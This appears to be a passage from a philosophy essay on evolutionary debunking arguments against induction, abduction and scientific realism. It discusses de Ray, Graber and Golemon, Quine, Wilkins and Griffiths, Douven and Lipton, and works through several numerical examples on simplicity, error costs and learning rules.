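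The argument therefore depends on whether simplicity is more like a microscope or more like counting. A hunter who can count notices that two tigers entered a cave and only one came out, and a physicist uses the same arithmetic on particles. Nobody thinks it's a miracle that counting works in both cases, because its correctness doesn't depend on what is being counted. If there is an equally general reason why simpler theories do better, Graber and Golemon's rule about methods and fields does not apply.

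Statisticians have found a partial reason of this kind. A theory with more adjustable numbers will nearly always fit the existing data better, but some of the improvement comes from fitting random errors that will not recur. The Akaike Information Criterion corrects for this. If k is the number of adjustable quantities in a model, and L is the probability that the model gives to the data when one sets those quantities as favourably as possible, then:

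AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Lower scores are better. Suppose one model has two adjustable quantities and ln L = −50, and another has five and ln L = −48. The second fits better, but it scores 10 + 96 = 106 and the first scores 4 + 100 = 104, so by this criterion the simpler model is better. The same reasoning applies to crop yields and particle tracks.

Akaike's criterion doesn't cover the cases that matter most to realists. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton points out that neither the contest between Copernicus and Ptolemy nor the choice between one neutrino and two was essentially about random error. The criterion also estimates how well a model will predict, and a model can predict well without truly describing what lies behind the data. It therefore gives a general reason to prefer simple models for forecasting, which even an anti-realist could welcome.

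### Whether simplicity is a stand-in

Christophe de Ray, who published his own evolutionary argument in 2020, doubts that simplicity is the right target. He cites the philosopher Elliott Sober's view that scientists who appeal to simplicity are really appealing to how well a theory fits their background beliefs. If so, science may have no general preference for simplicity whose history needs explaining, only many particular judgements that people describe with the same word.

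The neutrino shows how this might work. Physicists needed something to carry away the missing energy. Positing a second particle would have added a claim with no evidence of its own, so they could leave it out without preferring simpler theories. But this reasoning only supports the claim that there is *at least* one unseen particle. The claim that there is exactly one is as strong as the claim that there are exactly two, and a physicist who accepts it has either gone beyond the evidence or relied on other things she knows about particles. On Sober's view, she has relied on background knowledge, which comes from physics rather than from her ancestors' experience.

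Replying to de Ray in *On the Difficulty of the Evolutionary Debunking of Scientific Realism*, Golemon and Graber (2021) concede that their original argument probably fails if simplicity is only a stand-in. They propose extending it to all the theoretical virtues that go beyond fit with the data, whatever those turn out to be. They argue that people have a deeply rooted disposition to reason abductively, which premodern humans presumably shared, and that abduction always involves such virtues. Preferences for these virtues are therefore also older than the first approximately true scientific theory. Their origin either had nothing to do with truth or involved truth in some other field, such as understanding people, and in both cases their success in physics would be a miracle. Golemon and Graber add that vindicating some of the virtues would not help much, because scientists would still be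 relying on the others.

That last claim is too strong, since the harm a bad criterion does depends on how much weight scientists give it. Including fit with background beliefs among the targets is a bigger problem. Truths never contradict each other, so if a physicist's background beliefs are true, rejecting theories that contradict them is a sound policy in any field, and it is no miracle that it works for particles. Golemon and Graber would have to argue that the background beliefs are themselves suspect because earlier scientists used the virtues to select them. Perhaps those scientists did, but then Golemon and Graber would have to trace the history of physics back through each of those choices, and at every stage scientists also relied on experiments to choose.

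Norton goes further than Sober and denies that abduction is a single method. He expected to find an ingredient in the famous examples that gives good explanations their force as evidence, but he reports that he failed. Instead, he usually found an inference in two steps. First, scientists show that their favoured theory does better than its rivals, because the evidence contradicts the rivals or because the rivals incur an "evidential debt", meaning that they need further assumptions which nothing supports. Then they conclude that the favoured theory is the best, assuming that nobody has overlooked a better one.

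One of his examples is from Darwin, who noticed that upland geese have webbed feet although they rarely go near water. Descent from water birds explains the feet. Someone who thinks God created each species separately has to suppose, without evidence, some further reason for them. Darwin considered the objection that explaining many facts is "an unsafe method of arguing", and answered that people use it in judging "the common events of life" and that great scientists have used it too. He thus relied openly on the step from everyday life to science that Graber and Golemon question. If Norton is right, this general defence was unnecessary, because a body of facts about geese and other animals supported the inference.

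Norton also complains that philosophers illustrate abduction mostly with stories about people, such as inferring from bootprints in fresh snow that somebody has walked by. In those cases the right explanation is obvious and considering others is a formality, whereas in science the hard work is showing that other explanations fail. This partly supports Graber and Golemon, since our ease in explaining human behaviour is a poor reason for confidence about physics. But it also suggests that scientists depend on that ease less than the debunking argument assumes. Norton's second step is more exposed to the debunking argument, because when scientists conclude that nobody has missed a better theory, they are trusting the human imagination, which selection did not shape for thinking up theories of matter.

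### A caveman who expects no causes

De Ray's own argument targets an assumption that he thinks every abduction involves, so it avoids disputes about which virtues matter. Suppose your cheese has disappeared overnight, there are little dark pellets on the kitchen floor, and you conclude that there is a mouse. You have moved from "a mouse would best explain this" to "a mouse does explain this", which is sensible only if there is likely to be an explanation at all. If cheese often vanished and pellets often appeared for no reason, the best available explanation would usually be false. De Ray concludes that people who reason abductively must believe that facts generally have explanations.

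He allows exceptions, such as the outcomes of chance processes, and "generally" is enough for his purpose. If a proportion p of the facts in some field have explanations, and scientists find an explanation that exists with probability q, they will be right about p × q of the time. With p = 0.95 and q = 0.9, they succeed in about 86 per cent of cases. With p = 0.3 and the same q, they succeed in only 27 per cent, even though they judge explanations equally well.

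De Ray thinks we hold this belief because of an innate intuition. He cites developmental research which suggests that infants and young children expect events to have causes, and that they imagine invisible forces behind the movement of lifeless objects and hidden essences behind the features of animals and plants. He calls the intuition metaphysical because it concerns the character of the world as a whole. His argument then has two premises:

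1. If evolutionary theory implies that the truth of our innate metaphysical intuitions does nothing to explain why we rely on them, then anyone who believes the theory should distrust them.
2. Evolutionary theory does imply this.

It follows that anyone who believes evolutionary theory should distrust these intuitions, including the intuition that facts generally have explanations. The first premise applies the Lucky Accident principle. Since realists believe evolutionary theory and depend on abduction, de Ray thinks their position undermines itself. He presents this as a "Darwinian dilemma" for them.

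To support the second premise, De Ray has to show that our ancestors would have gained nothing from having a true intuition here. An opponent might say that a hunter who did not believe in lasting animals behind his experiences would give up the chase once his prey was out of sight, and would stop running from a tiger once he could no longer see or hear it. De Ray answers with Og, a caveman who is a Humean empiricist. Og expects his experiences to follow stable patterns, but doesn't think anything underlies or explains those patterns. For him, a tiger is just a bundle of sensations that may cease to exist when nobody perceives it.

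When Og loses sight of the tiger, he keeps running. He has learned that people whose tiger-sensations have just stopped very often have them again soon unless they run, and that some of those sensations hurt. So he acts as his neighbour does, who believes there is a solid animal behind the bushes, and he is just as likely to leave descendants. De Ray adds that Og might find it useful to talk as if there were hidden animals, just as we say that an ant "wants" to protect its nest without believing that it wants anything. Even if assuming that nearby events had explanations helped our ancestors, it is hard to see how being right about distant galaxies or microscopic events could have helped them.

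The example is convincing for the tiger, because Og has met this pattern many times, but less convincing for something new. Suppose Og finds a companion dead at a spring, with no wounds. His neighbour thinks that something must have killed the man, and stays away from the water. Og has seen no past pattern of such deaths beside springs, so he may well drink. De Ray could give him a more general pattern to follow, for instance that surprising events nearly always turn out to accompany other events that could have been used to predict them. Og would then search for whatever accompanied the death, and would be as careful as his neighbour. But this general expectation is very close to the belief that facts have explanations. The more competent Og becomes, the less he differs from a person who reasons abductively, until the only difference is that he denies there is anything underlying the patterns.

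That remaining difference matters to a realist, who wants to infer electrons and not just patterns in experience. Og's case shows that selection could have favored neither of the two views of what lies beneath experience. It does not show that selection was unaffected by whether people searched for hidden connections, or by whether there were any to find. William Talbott's suggestion that scientific ability is a by-product of a general talent for learning would fit this more modest reading.

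Og also depends on induction. He would die quickly in a world without stable patterns, so de Ray's argument gives no reason to think that a tendency to expect such patterns arose independently of whether they exist. Separating induction from abduction in this way looks awkward if Harman was right that induction is a kind of abduction. De Ray can reply that Og uses induction without abduction, since he expects the tiger to reappear without supposing that anything explains its earlier appearances.

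### Defending abduction by abduction

Golemon and Graber reply that even if de Ray has debunked the intuition, ordinary induction still supports the belief that facts have explanations. We know why the glass broke, why the tree fell over and why leaves change colour in autumn. They say that the overwhelming majority of the facts we have come across have explanations, so we can infer that facts generally do.

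However, these examples are all familiar objects, while the belief that de Ray attacks extends to the whole universe. Golemon and Graber generalise from glasses and trees to everything, but their own argument depends on the claim that success in one field is no reason to expect success in a very different one. An opponent of both arguments could use this induction, but Golemon and Graber cannot easily use it and keep their case against the theoretical virtues.

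They see a second problem, which de Ray himself had raised in discussing the success of science. We learn that the facts in the sample have explanations by abduction. For example, we infer that a stone broke the glass because a stone would best explain the pieces. The evidence for abduction's assumption that facts have explanations therefore comes from abduction itself. Realists often argue similarly that the predictive success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true, and that scientists' methods must therefore be reliable. De Ray replies that this too is an inference to the best explanation. The realist must already believe that the success has an explanation before she can infer what it is, so the success cannot be her reason for believing that facts have explanations.

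Golemon and Graber answer that the most influential realists, such as Richard Boyd, openly use abduction to defend abduction. De Ray's argument would work only if this practice were viciously circular for independent reasons. Golemon and Graber also think few realists would accept that abduction depends on a metaphysical intuition.

The realist argues from the premise that science has been successful to the conclusion that abduction is reliable. Her argument is circular because she uses abduction to get from one to the other, not because the conclusion is one of the premises. Such an argument is worth something only if a bad rule would fail the same test, and some bad rules pass it. A community that always accepted the *worst* explanation of its evidence would find that its predictions nearly always failed. The worst explanation of these failures is that the community's rule is reliable,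 so its members would conclude that it is. An argument of this form can therefore show that a rule is consistent with its own results, but it can't persuade anyone who has a reason to doubt the rule.

Whether the circle is vicious depends on what the realist uses it for. If she trusts abduction and nobody has given her a reason not to, she can use it to learn more about when it works, as people use their eyes to learn about eyesight. But once she has a specific reason to doubt abduction, she can't use abduction to answer it, just as Koon's Alex can't answer his own doubt by citing the geese he sees. So if de Ray's argument gives realists a defeater for abduction, the appeal to Boyd's practice does not remove it. Golemon and Graber are wrong to think that the viciousness must come from independent reasons, because the debunking argument would itself supply the reason.

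But de Ray may not have given realists such a defeater. He claims that abduction works only if facts generally have explanations, and infers that a person must believe this before using abduction. Eyesight works only if light travels in fairly straight lines, yet children see well without believing anything about light. If every rule of inference required a prior belief that the rule was sound, nobody could draw a conclusion by *modus ponens* without first accepting a further premise about *modus ponens*, and then another about how to apply that premise. A realist can therefore deny that the innate intuition supports her abductions, and say that people form this belief because they already reason abductively. De Ray would then have to show that the reliability of abduction does nothing to explain why we use it. Golemon and Graber think that claim is plainly false, since natural selection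 would have eliminated an unreliable method that people use constantly.

They mention an obvious reply, which an anonymous reviewer suggested. De Ray could copy their strategy by granting that abduction is reliable in everyday life and doubting it only in science. They object that he would then have to reject abduction in science even when the evidence alone decides between theories, whereas they attack only the virtues used to choose between theories once the evidence has been exhausted. The two arguments do differ in scope, but de Ray could restrict his doubt to explanations that refer to things nobody can observe, and the arguments would then be much the same.

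Abduction can also be tested without circular reasoning. If many abductions have turned out correct when people were later able to look, ordinary induction supports the method. Adams and Leverrier inferred that Neptune existed, for example, and astronomers soon saw it. The planet was far outside anything that mattered to our ancestors, so this is some evidence that abduction also works in new fields. Van Fraassen could fairly object that every such case concerns something people eventually observed, and that people will never observe electrons.

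### One reasoner or many

Jiménez-Rolland (2026), in *Disputas fronterizas en torno a la posibilidad del conocimiento*, thinks that both arguments go wrong before they get to evolution, and gives them a common form. Realists say that what makes theories true is independent of our minds, and evolutionists say that selection influenced the principles by which we accept theories. The debunker asks the realist to explain how these claims fit together, and claims that the realist can offer only a lucky coincidence or an explanation that falls short of scientific standards. Jiménez-Rolland thinks that the arguments might reduce our confidence in the combination of realism and evolution, but do not show that the two are incompatible.

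Jiménez-Rolland first objects that both arguments rely on a contentious picture of scientific reasoning. De Ray takes science to consist mainly of inference to the best explanation, but philosophers disagree about whether explaining something means giving its causes, describing a mechanism, unifying it with other facts or something else. Why the best explanation is likely to be true depends on the answer. Graber and Golemon give simplicity a decisive role, whereas scientists routinely trade it off against fit with the evidence, and want a theory to be simple only as far as it still fits well enough. Jiménez-Rolland argues that starting from such descriptions makes it extremely hard to show that science leads to truth, even before considering evolution.

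This is a reasonable complaint, and Norton's difficulties in finding a single rule of abduction support it. It is less damaging to Graber and Golemon than it looks, because even if scientists trade simplicity off against fit, they can still use simplicity to choose between theories that fit equally well. Graber and Golemon also admit that their case studies rest on disputed readings of history. De Ray's argument is vulnerable in a different way. He needs to claim only that scientists assume there are explanations to be found, but if "explanation" can mean several things, it is unclear which assumption children are supposed to have inherited.

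Jiménez-Rolland's second criticism is that both arguments treat individual reasoning as the only origin of science. Scientists work in groups, and philosophers of science have argued for about sixty years that the social organisation of research accounts for some of its success. A person with poor judgement about theories can still contribute to a reliable result if rivals check her work and laboratories repeat her experiments. An evolutionary explanation of science would therefore have to include the abilities that let people coordinate closely.

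De Ray did consider something similar. James Ladyman and Don Ross share his distrust of untutored metaphysical intuition, but think that scientific institutions can take us beyond the limits of individual minds. De Ray answers that a realist's reason for trusting those institutions is their success, so she still relies on abduction. Criticism also has limits, because it works best when people make different mistakes. If everyone has inherited the same preference for simple theories, a referee is likely to share it with the author. Experiments can overrule a shared preference, but not when the rival theories predict the same results. Jiménez-Rolland suggests where an explanation might be found, but doesn't claim to have worked one out.

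He also questions the assumption that a trait's function must explain its origin. Biologists call a trait an *exaptation* if it arose for one reason and now does something else. Feathers, for example, may have kept animals warm before any of them could fly. Similarly, a preference that first helped people understand their neighbours might have survived among scientists because it helped science. That would answer Graber and Golemon's objection about dates, provided that the preference helped by picking out true theories. Many of the scientists Riesch interviewed thought the preference only made their work easier.

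## The case that natural selection favoured reliable inference

Debunkers of induction and abduction must claim that people would have ended up with these methods whether or not the methods were reliable. Many philosophers who accept the same evolutionary history think this claim is false. Their case is strongest for everyday matters such as food and predators, where a bad inference could kill. They need a further argument to extend it to science, because our ancestors' survival never depended on their theories of matter.

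### Creatures that generalise badly

Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, argued that every reasonable expectation depends on resemblance. Someone who expects a second flame to hurt because the first one did must already treat the two flames as alike. To learn a word, a child must notice that both the present occasion and the sound she hears resemble those from earlier uses of the word. People therefore need some sense of similarity before they can learn anything from experience. Quine offered a Darwinian explanation of why the sense they have should suit the world. Creatures that are always wrong in their inductions, he wrote, "have a pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind".

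This is a fairly modest conjecture. In a passage reproduced in the Evolving Thoughts blog post *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine credits selection with our sense of similarity only insofar as that sense gives us "reasonable success in our primitive inductions and expectations". Selection also favours creatures that generalise better than their neighbours, even if they may still not generalise very well. And it could not have favoured people who think in terms of "green" over people who think in terms of "grue", since the two behave alike until the date in the definition of "grue".

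Quine was writing about mistaken inductions, but Plantinga imagines a man, Paul, who has false beliefs and survives because he runs from tigers in order to pet them. Fales (1996), in *Plantinga's Case Against Naturalistic Epistemology*, argues that evolutionary theory nevertheless gives us strong reasons to expect our faculties to be generally reliable. A creature that reasons combines beliefs to work out what to do in situations it has never met, rather than having one fixed action for each belief. Fales denies that any general procedure could turn false premises into reliably successful action.

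Suppose a gatherer avoids a rocky hillside because she believes it is haunted. The hillside is full of venomous snakes, so her false belief keeps her safe. But she also believes that ghosts come out only after dark. Reasoning correctly from these beliefs, she climbs the hill at noon and a snake bites her. A special rule of inference about ghosts might have stopped her, but it would not help when she reasoned from another false belief, such as that the river is shallow. If she believed instead that there were snakes on the hill, she could reason about them with the same rules she uses for everything else.

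Graber and Golemon accept that Fales's objection undermines Plantinga's original argument, and they treat it as a challenge for any revised version. The objection works less well against Paul's belief that every plant and animal is a witch. This mistake doesn't harm his reasoning about food, because he makes it about everything. He still has to learn which witches are good to eat and expect others that look the same to be good too, so his inductions are as reliable as anyone's. Mistakes like his make it harder to show that most of our beliefs are true, but they aren't a problem for someone who only wants to defend induction.

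### Truth as a means to fitness

Wilkins and Griffiths argue in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in three domains* that forming true beliefs is a means to fitness, as finding food efficiently is, and not an alternative to it. Debunkers often contrast truth with fitness. The philosopher Stephen Stich, for example, wrote that natural selection "does not care about truth; it cares only about reproductive success". Wilkins and Griffiths think this contrast is a mistake, and they use frogs to explain why. Most frogs call to one another, but some signal by waving a back leg. Waving is silent, which might help a frog to avoid predators, and it also works where there is too much noise to hear a call. Biologists can ask which of these effects selection favoured. It was probably the second, because leg-waving has evolved several times, in species that live in noisy, fast-running streams. But it would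 make no sense to ask whether leg-waving evolved because it works in noise *or* because it increases fitness, since working in noise is how it increases fitness.

This refutes a bad argument, but it doesn't show that selection favoured true beliefs. Boucher (2020), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments, commonsense and scepticism*, calls truth-tracking and fitness-tracking "potentially complementary" hypotheses. The word "potentially" matters because beliefs might have increased fitness in some way other than by tracking the truth. Wilkins and Griffiths therefore add an argument by elimination. Selection would have worked against an organ that uses as much energy as the human brain if it had brought no advantage. Calling that advantage "fitness" explains nothing, and they find it hard to see what it could have been except tracking the truth.

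This argument seems a little hasty, because beliefs might also help people to impress their neighbours or hold a group together, and a large brain does much besides forming beliefs. The argument makes it likely that beliefs were usually advantageous because they were true, but not that this holds for every sort of belief.

Griffiths and Wilkins (2010), in *When do evolutionary explanations of belief debunk belief?*, therefore take morality, religion and science separately, and ask whether the truth of beliefs about each subject is connected to evolutionary success. They call an argument that makes such a connection a *Milvian bridge*, after the battle in 312 that Constantine supposedly won because his Christian beliefs were true. Everyday beliefs have this connection. A man who jumps because he believes there is a ditch in front of him benefits if the ditch is there and wastes energy if it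 isn't. Religious beliefs lack the connection, they argue, because the leading accounts of how these beliefs evolved explain their effects on reproduction without reference to their truth. The belief in monsters that kept Koon's child safely in bed also lacks it.

We can ask whether a method of inference would have spread if it had been unreliable where people used it. The habit of expecting similar berries to have similar effects is useful only where they usually do, so its reliability about berries helps to explain why people have it. If so, a debunker cannot claim that the origin of induction had nothing to do with its reliability, although she can still ask how far that reliability extends beyond berries.

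### When false alarms are cheap

The usual objection is that selection has often favoured error. Psychologists have found that healthy people repeatedly commit the same fallacies in simple reasoning tasks, and that most overrate themselves and their prospects. A common explanation is that some mistakes are more harmful than others.

Suppose that a bird nesting on the ground hears a rustle, and that one rustle in ten comes from a predator. Failing to flee from a predator costs 100 units of fitness. Fleeing when there is none costs 1 unit, and for simplicity fleeing from a real predator costs nothing. If p is the probability of a predator, then:

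expected cost of staying = 100p

expected cost of fleeing = 1 − p

Fleeing is better when 100p > 1 − p, which means when p is greater than 1/101 (just under 1 per cent). At p = 0.1, the average loss is 10 from staying and 0.9 from fleeing. The bird should therefore flee every time, although nine out of ten flights will be needless.

A bird can flee at every rustle without falsely expecting a predator each time. An accurate bird might correctly put the probability of a predator at 0.1, and flee whenever the probability is above 1/101. An alarmist bird might multiply the true odds of a predator by 100, and flee whenever it thinks a predator is more likely than not. Here the true odds are 1 to 9, so the alarmist puts them at 100 to 9, a probability of about 0.92. The two birds would flee on exactly the same occasions, because multiplying by 100 turns odds of 1 to 100 into even odds. If fleeing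 is all that matters, selection cannot favour one over the other. So when one kind of error does more harm than the other, we have a reason to expect biased action, but not necessarily biased belief.

The birds behave differently once they use the same estimate for another decision. Suppose they must also decide whether to abandon the nest. They lose 30 units if they leave, and 100 if they stay and there is a predator. Staying loses them 10 on average, so the accurate bird stays. The alarmist expects to lose 92 by staying, so it leaves and is 20 units worse off on average. It could avoid this with another distortion for decisions about nests, and another for each further kind of decision. A creature that uses the same information for many purposes, as human beings do, does better with an accurate estimate and a separate threshold for each purpose. An animal with only one decision to make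 gains nothing from accuracy, and its exaggerated beliefs might even take fewer resources to produce.

Wilkins and Griffiths likewise think that the value of a belief under uncertainty comes from its fit with the world. They add that a creature with limited information cannot reduce its false alarms without missing more real dangers, nor can it put all its energy into being right. Methods that take less effort can even produce more true answers. Suppose a person has 100 units of effort. A careful method that takes 10 units per question and is right 95 per cent of the time gives her ten answers, of which nine or ten are true. A rough method that takes 2 units and is right 80 per cent of the time gives her fifty answers, of which about forty are true. Vlerick and Broadbent, in *Evolution and Epistemic Justification*, apply this reasoning to people's tendency to ignore how common something is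 when they judge whether they have come across it. Taking frequency into account requires effort, and they think it rarely made much difference in natural environments.

Wilkins and Griffiths conclude that creatures track truth optimally if they get "as much relevant truth as they can afford" and accept no more error than they must to get it. A creature can meet this standard and still be unreliable about a particular subject. If the alarmist bird forms the belief "there is a predator" at every rustle, nine out of ten of these beliefs are false, but its mechanism might still be the best its resources allow.

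Induction may have biases of this kind. A man who falls ill once after eating a red berry and never eats one again has generalised from a single case. If there is plenty of other food, he loses little by avoiding red berries, and doing so may save his life. He may not believe that all red berries are poisonous, but if he does, selection would not favour correcting the belief. A defender of induction should therefore expect selection to have made people careful about dangers, and not equally accurate about everything.

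### Perceptions that show only what is useful

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues have modelled the contrast between truth and fitness mathematically, under the slogan "fitness beats truth". In their models, creatures whose perceptions estimate the true state of the world compete with creatures whose perceptions reflect only the payoffs of acting. For most ways of assigning payoffs to states of the world, the creatures that perceive only payoffs drive out the others.

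Suppose, for example, that pools of water have eight levels of salt, that only levels 3 to 6 are safe to drink, and that two creatures can each see only two colours. The first sees levels 1 to 4 as blue and levels 5 to 8 as red, so its colours follow the real order of saltiness. But half the blue pools and half the red pools are safe, so the colours don't help it decide where to drink. The second sees levels 3 to 6 as blue and the rest as red. It always chooses a safe pool, though it cannot tell very fresh water from very salty water.

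The result assumes that the creatures' senses are too coarse to distinguish all eight salt levels. A creature that could distinguish them would choose just as well. It also assumes that the creatures use the pools for only one purpose. If they also preserved meat in the saltiest water, the creature that confuses level 1 with level 8 would do badly. Hoffman's general result counts every possible assignment of payoffs, including many in which similar states have very different effects on an animal. In the real world, slightly more salt usually has a slightly different effect.

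Even without these objections, the result is mainly a problem for the view that perception shows us the world as it is. The successful creature's "blue" still correctly indicates that a pool is safe to drink, and the creature relies on blue-looking pools having the same effect tomorrow as they do today. Its perceptions may not show it which of two pools is saltier, but they would be useless if its inductions from them were unreliable.

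### Simulating the evolution of inductive reasoners

Igor Douven has tried to show how selection could make people good at induction. In *Explaining the Success of Induction*, he simulated communities of reasoners who learn from the world and from one another. Each reasoner has one of the learning rules known as Carnapian λ rules, after the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. In the simplest case, where an observation has two possible results, a reasoner who has seen one of them k times in n observations puts its probability next time at:

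(k + λ/2) / (n + λ)

The number λ measures how slowly she learns. Suppose she has made ten observations and seen one of two possible results eight times. If λ is 2, her estimate for that result is 9/12, or 0.75. If λ is 20, it is 18/30, or 0.6, because she gives more weight to her starting assumption that the two results are equally likely. With a low λ, she learns quickly but is more easily misled by an unlucky run of observations.

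Douven combined these rules with the Hegselmann–Krause model, in which people adjust their opinions partly towards those of people they regard as peers. Three numbers describe each reasoner in his simulations: her rate of learning, how readily she counts people as peers, and how much weight she gives to those she doesn't. He then used an evolutionary algorithm, a program that imitates selection and variation, in which reasoners reproduced according to how close they got to the truth and how quickly. Later generations had better combinations of the three numbers. On average, the last generation deviated from the truth by a third as much as the first and approached it six times as fast.

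Douven says that the simulations show how we might become successful inductive reasoners, but that it does not follow that evolution made *us* such reasoners. That caution is justified, because the simulated reasoners reproduce according to their accuracy, so the model assumes the connection between truth and reproduction that debunkers dispute. They also all use inductive rules from the start. The simulations therefore show that selection can improve inductive reasoners once accuracy is an advantage, but not how creatures came to reason inductively.

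They also take place in a stable environment, and Douven considers the objection that this assumption relies on induction. He replies that Gerhard Schurz has justified it. Schurz argues that to answer Hume we need only show that we can't do better than induction, not that induction is reliable. He proves that in every possible world the best policy is to choose our methods of prediction by their past success, and adds that inductive methods have in fact been more successful than others.

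Sterkenburg (2021), in *On Explaining the Success of Induction*, objects that Schurz's argument does not justify the assumption that the environment suits induction. This seems right. If Schurz's proof holds in every possible world, it holds in worlds with no stable patterns, where every method does badly, so it cannot be a reason to think that ours is a regular world. Sterkenburg also denies that Douven has answered the question Schurz left open. A policy can be the best available without being any good, so we still need to explain why induction has been so successful.

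Douven's assumption of a stable environment begs the question against Hume, who wanted a reason to expect nature to remain regular. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, since by the no-free-lunch theorem no way of learning does better than another on average across all possible environments. But an evolutionary debunker cannot object to assuming regularity in the past, because she already believes that our ancestors lived in a fairly regular world. Selection could not have produced eyes or wings if the features that helped one generation had no tendency to help the next. She can still ask whether a method suited to those regularities also suits the ones that physicists study.

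### From folk physics to physics

Wilkins and Griffiths admit that there is no direct Milvian bridge for science. Selection favoured minds that tracked truth in the human *Umwelt*, the part of the world that humans perceive and deal with, not minds that could do calculus or quantum mechanics. They propose an indirect bridge instead. Scientists support their conclusions and new methods with data and arguments, which other people can judge with the faculties they use in ordinary life. Those faculties can also correct one another. A straight stick looks bent in water, for example, but running a hand along it shows that it is straight.

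Vlerick and Broadbent agree that the general evolutionary sceptic is wrong, but they think this proposal needs more detail. Showing that evolution does not make all our beliefs unreliable doesn't show that beliefs about some particular subject are reliable. They reject the idea that faculties which work in everyday life must also work in science. One of their examples is folk physics. People think that a moving object contains a kind of push that runs out, and that objects naturally come to rest. These ideas are false, but they work well enough where there is friction. Similarly, people think of each species as having a hidden essence, which helps them guess how an unfamiliar animal will behave but conflicts with the theory of evolution.

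Vlerick and Broadbent describe the truths that common sense tracks as "shallow" and "narrow". They note that the psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams has used evolutionary considerations both to justify basic common sense and to undermine confidence in more complex ideas. Vlerick and Broadbent's examples are strong evidence against simply extending trust from one subject to another, but weaker evidence against Wilkins and Griffiths's indirect bridge, since people discovered what was wrong with folk physics by observation and argument.

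William Talbott suggests another way to extend the argument to science. If selection made our ancestors good learners, reliability in fields such as physics could have come as a by-product. An ability to learn is more likely to carry over to new subjects than a stock of fixed beliefs, because its function is to deal with things that the learner's parents never met. Vlerick and Broadbent report a hypothesis that would support this. It holds that humans evolved in remarkably unstable environments, so selection may have favoured people who could find food and recognise danger almost anywhere over people with instincts for one place.

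Learners can also change what they count as similar. Quine thought that people start with an animal sense of similarity and gradually replace it with standards drawn from scientific theories. A whale looks like a large fish, for example, but someone who knows that it has lungs and produces milk expects it to resemble a cow in other ways. She can find out that her inborn sense of similarity would have given her worse predictions.

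The by-product suggestion explains how people could be good at subjects that made no difference to their ancestors. De Ray objects that reliability acquired this way would still be an accident. Even if he is wrong, the suggestion can explain only so much, because learners improve when they can find out about their mistakes. A hunter who misreads a track goes hungry, and an astronomer who miscalculates an orbit fails to find the planet. When no observation could reveal a mistake, a talent for learning gives us no particular reason to expect the right answer.

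### Testing induction by induction

Vlerick and Broadbent would rather test each method in each field where people use it. They call this *Humean bootstrapping*. It is Humean because it starts from the fact that we cannot help relying on certain methods, and bootstrapping because we then use those methods to find out how reliable they are. The approach is circular, but they argue, following Lipton, that it is not worthless.

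Suppose you want to know whether a thermometer is reliable. You could assume that each of its past readings was correct and conclude that it has always been right and will go on being right. Lipton (2000), in *Tracking Track Records*, calls an argument like this *self-certifying*. It is worthless because a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees would also pass. You could instead compare its readings with those of other thermometers. If the others read 5 degrees on a cold morning and yours still reads 20, you know something is wrong. Both arguments infer future reliability from past reliability, but only the comparison could have shown that the thermometer was faulty. Lipton writes that in a good inductive inference, "if the conclusion had not been true, you would have ...".

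Lipton thinks that induction can pass the same kind of test. A meteorologist told him that "persistence forecasting", which predicts that tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's, still compared well with more sophisticated methods. Anyone can test this by writing down a forecast each evening and looking outside the next day. Doing so for a hundred days would be an inductive test of a method that is itself very close to simple induction. The method could fail, since every forecast would be wrong in a place where wet and dry days alternated.

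Lipton considers the worry that induction's record is no real test of it, because a bad record would tell us nothing about the future if induction were unreliable. He answers that the record is a real test if a bad one would have led us to stop believing in induction's reliability and become agnostic, even if it did not prove that induction will fail. The community that always accepts the worst explanation does not meet this standard, because its members would keep trusting their rule however often their predictions failed.

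As Lipton admits, none of this will persuade someone who refuses to use induction. But it can give those of us who already use it further evidence for it, and sometimes evidence against it. Vlerick and Broadbent point out that psychologists used ordinary human reasoning to discover how badly people reason about probability. Such investigations would be of little use if they always ended in our favour.

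### Checking one method against another

Bootstrapping is more convincing when a method is tested partly by other methods. Evans and Thébault (2020), in *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge*, use the term *inductive triangulation* for justifying one kind of inductive reasoning by another. Suppose someone trusts inferences from the past to the future but doubts inferences from nearby things to distant ones. Distant things have regularly resembled nearby things when people were able to observe them, so by her own standards she should expect this to continue. If she then accepts inferences to distant places, she can use them to support inferences from the electrons that physicists have tested to electrons in general.

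Evans and Thébault acknowledge that this leads to a regress, because each method needs another to support it. They don't claim to have answered a sceptic about all induction. But they think that anyone who accepts some inductive reasoning must let others use it to support a disputed kind. This applies to most evolutionary debunkers, since they accept a good deal of biology. If a debunker doubts one method because of its origin, she has to consider evidence from other methods about how well it works.

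Such checks are more reliable the more independent they are. Lipton mentions that the Apollo spacecraft carried three identical computers and followed the majority if one disagreed with the other two. This would protect the astronauts against a fault in one machine, but not against a mistake in the program that all three shared. Similarly, if selection had given all our methods the same bias, they might agree with one another and still be wrong. Instruments make this less likely, because the mercury in a thermometer expands when it gets warmer regardless of which beliefs were useful to our ancestors. But as Lipton notes, people still need theories to decide what an instrument measures, so instruments are not completely independent checks.

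Even so, this kind of checking extends far beyond everyday life. Evans and Thébault give the example of nuclear processes in the cores of stars, which nobody can manipulate and scientists can observe only partially. They regard the modern theories of these processes as uncontroversially established by conventional experiments. Lipton thinks that evidence can even track things nobody can observe. A cloud chamber is a device in which charged particles leave visible trails, and a trail is good evidence of an electron if it would not have been there without one.

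It is hard to know whether that condition holds. A physicist's grounds for thinking it does come largely from theories she accepted because they explained earlier results, and she can't observe the electron independently of those theories to check them. Lipton doesn't think she can settle the matter by arguing that her theories' success would be a miracle if they were false. Rival theories with the same successful consequences would explain that success equally well. In his view, the appeal to miracles adds nothing to the scientific evidence.

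Vlerick and Broadbent hope that bootstrapping will help in the debate about scientific realism. They think people have an innate drive to find the truth, which, together with criteria such as coherence, predictive accuracy, scope and simplicity, lets scientists overrule their intuitions. But Graber and Golemon attack simplicity as a criterion. When a simple theory and a complicated one make different predictions, scientists can find out which does better, and over many such cases learn how far to trust simplicity. If the two make the same predictions, however, no observation could show that the simpler one was false. Anyone who counts such cases as successes for simplicity has already relied on it to decide which theory was true, so the argument is self-certifying. A realist could appeal instead to simplicity's record in cases where the predictions differed, but that would extend trust from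 one field to another, which Vlerick and Broadbent say we may not do without a strong connection between the two.

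## Whether a method needs an explanation of its own reliability

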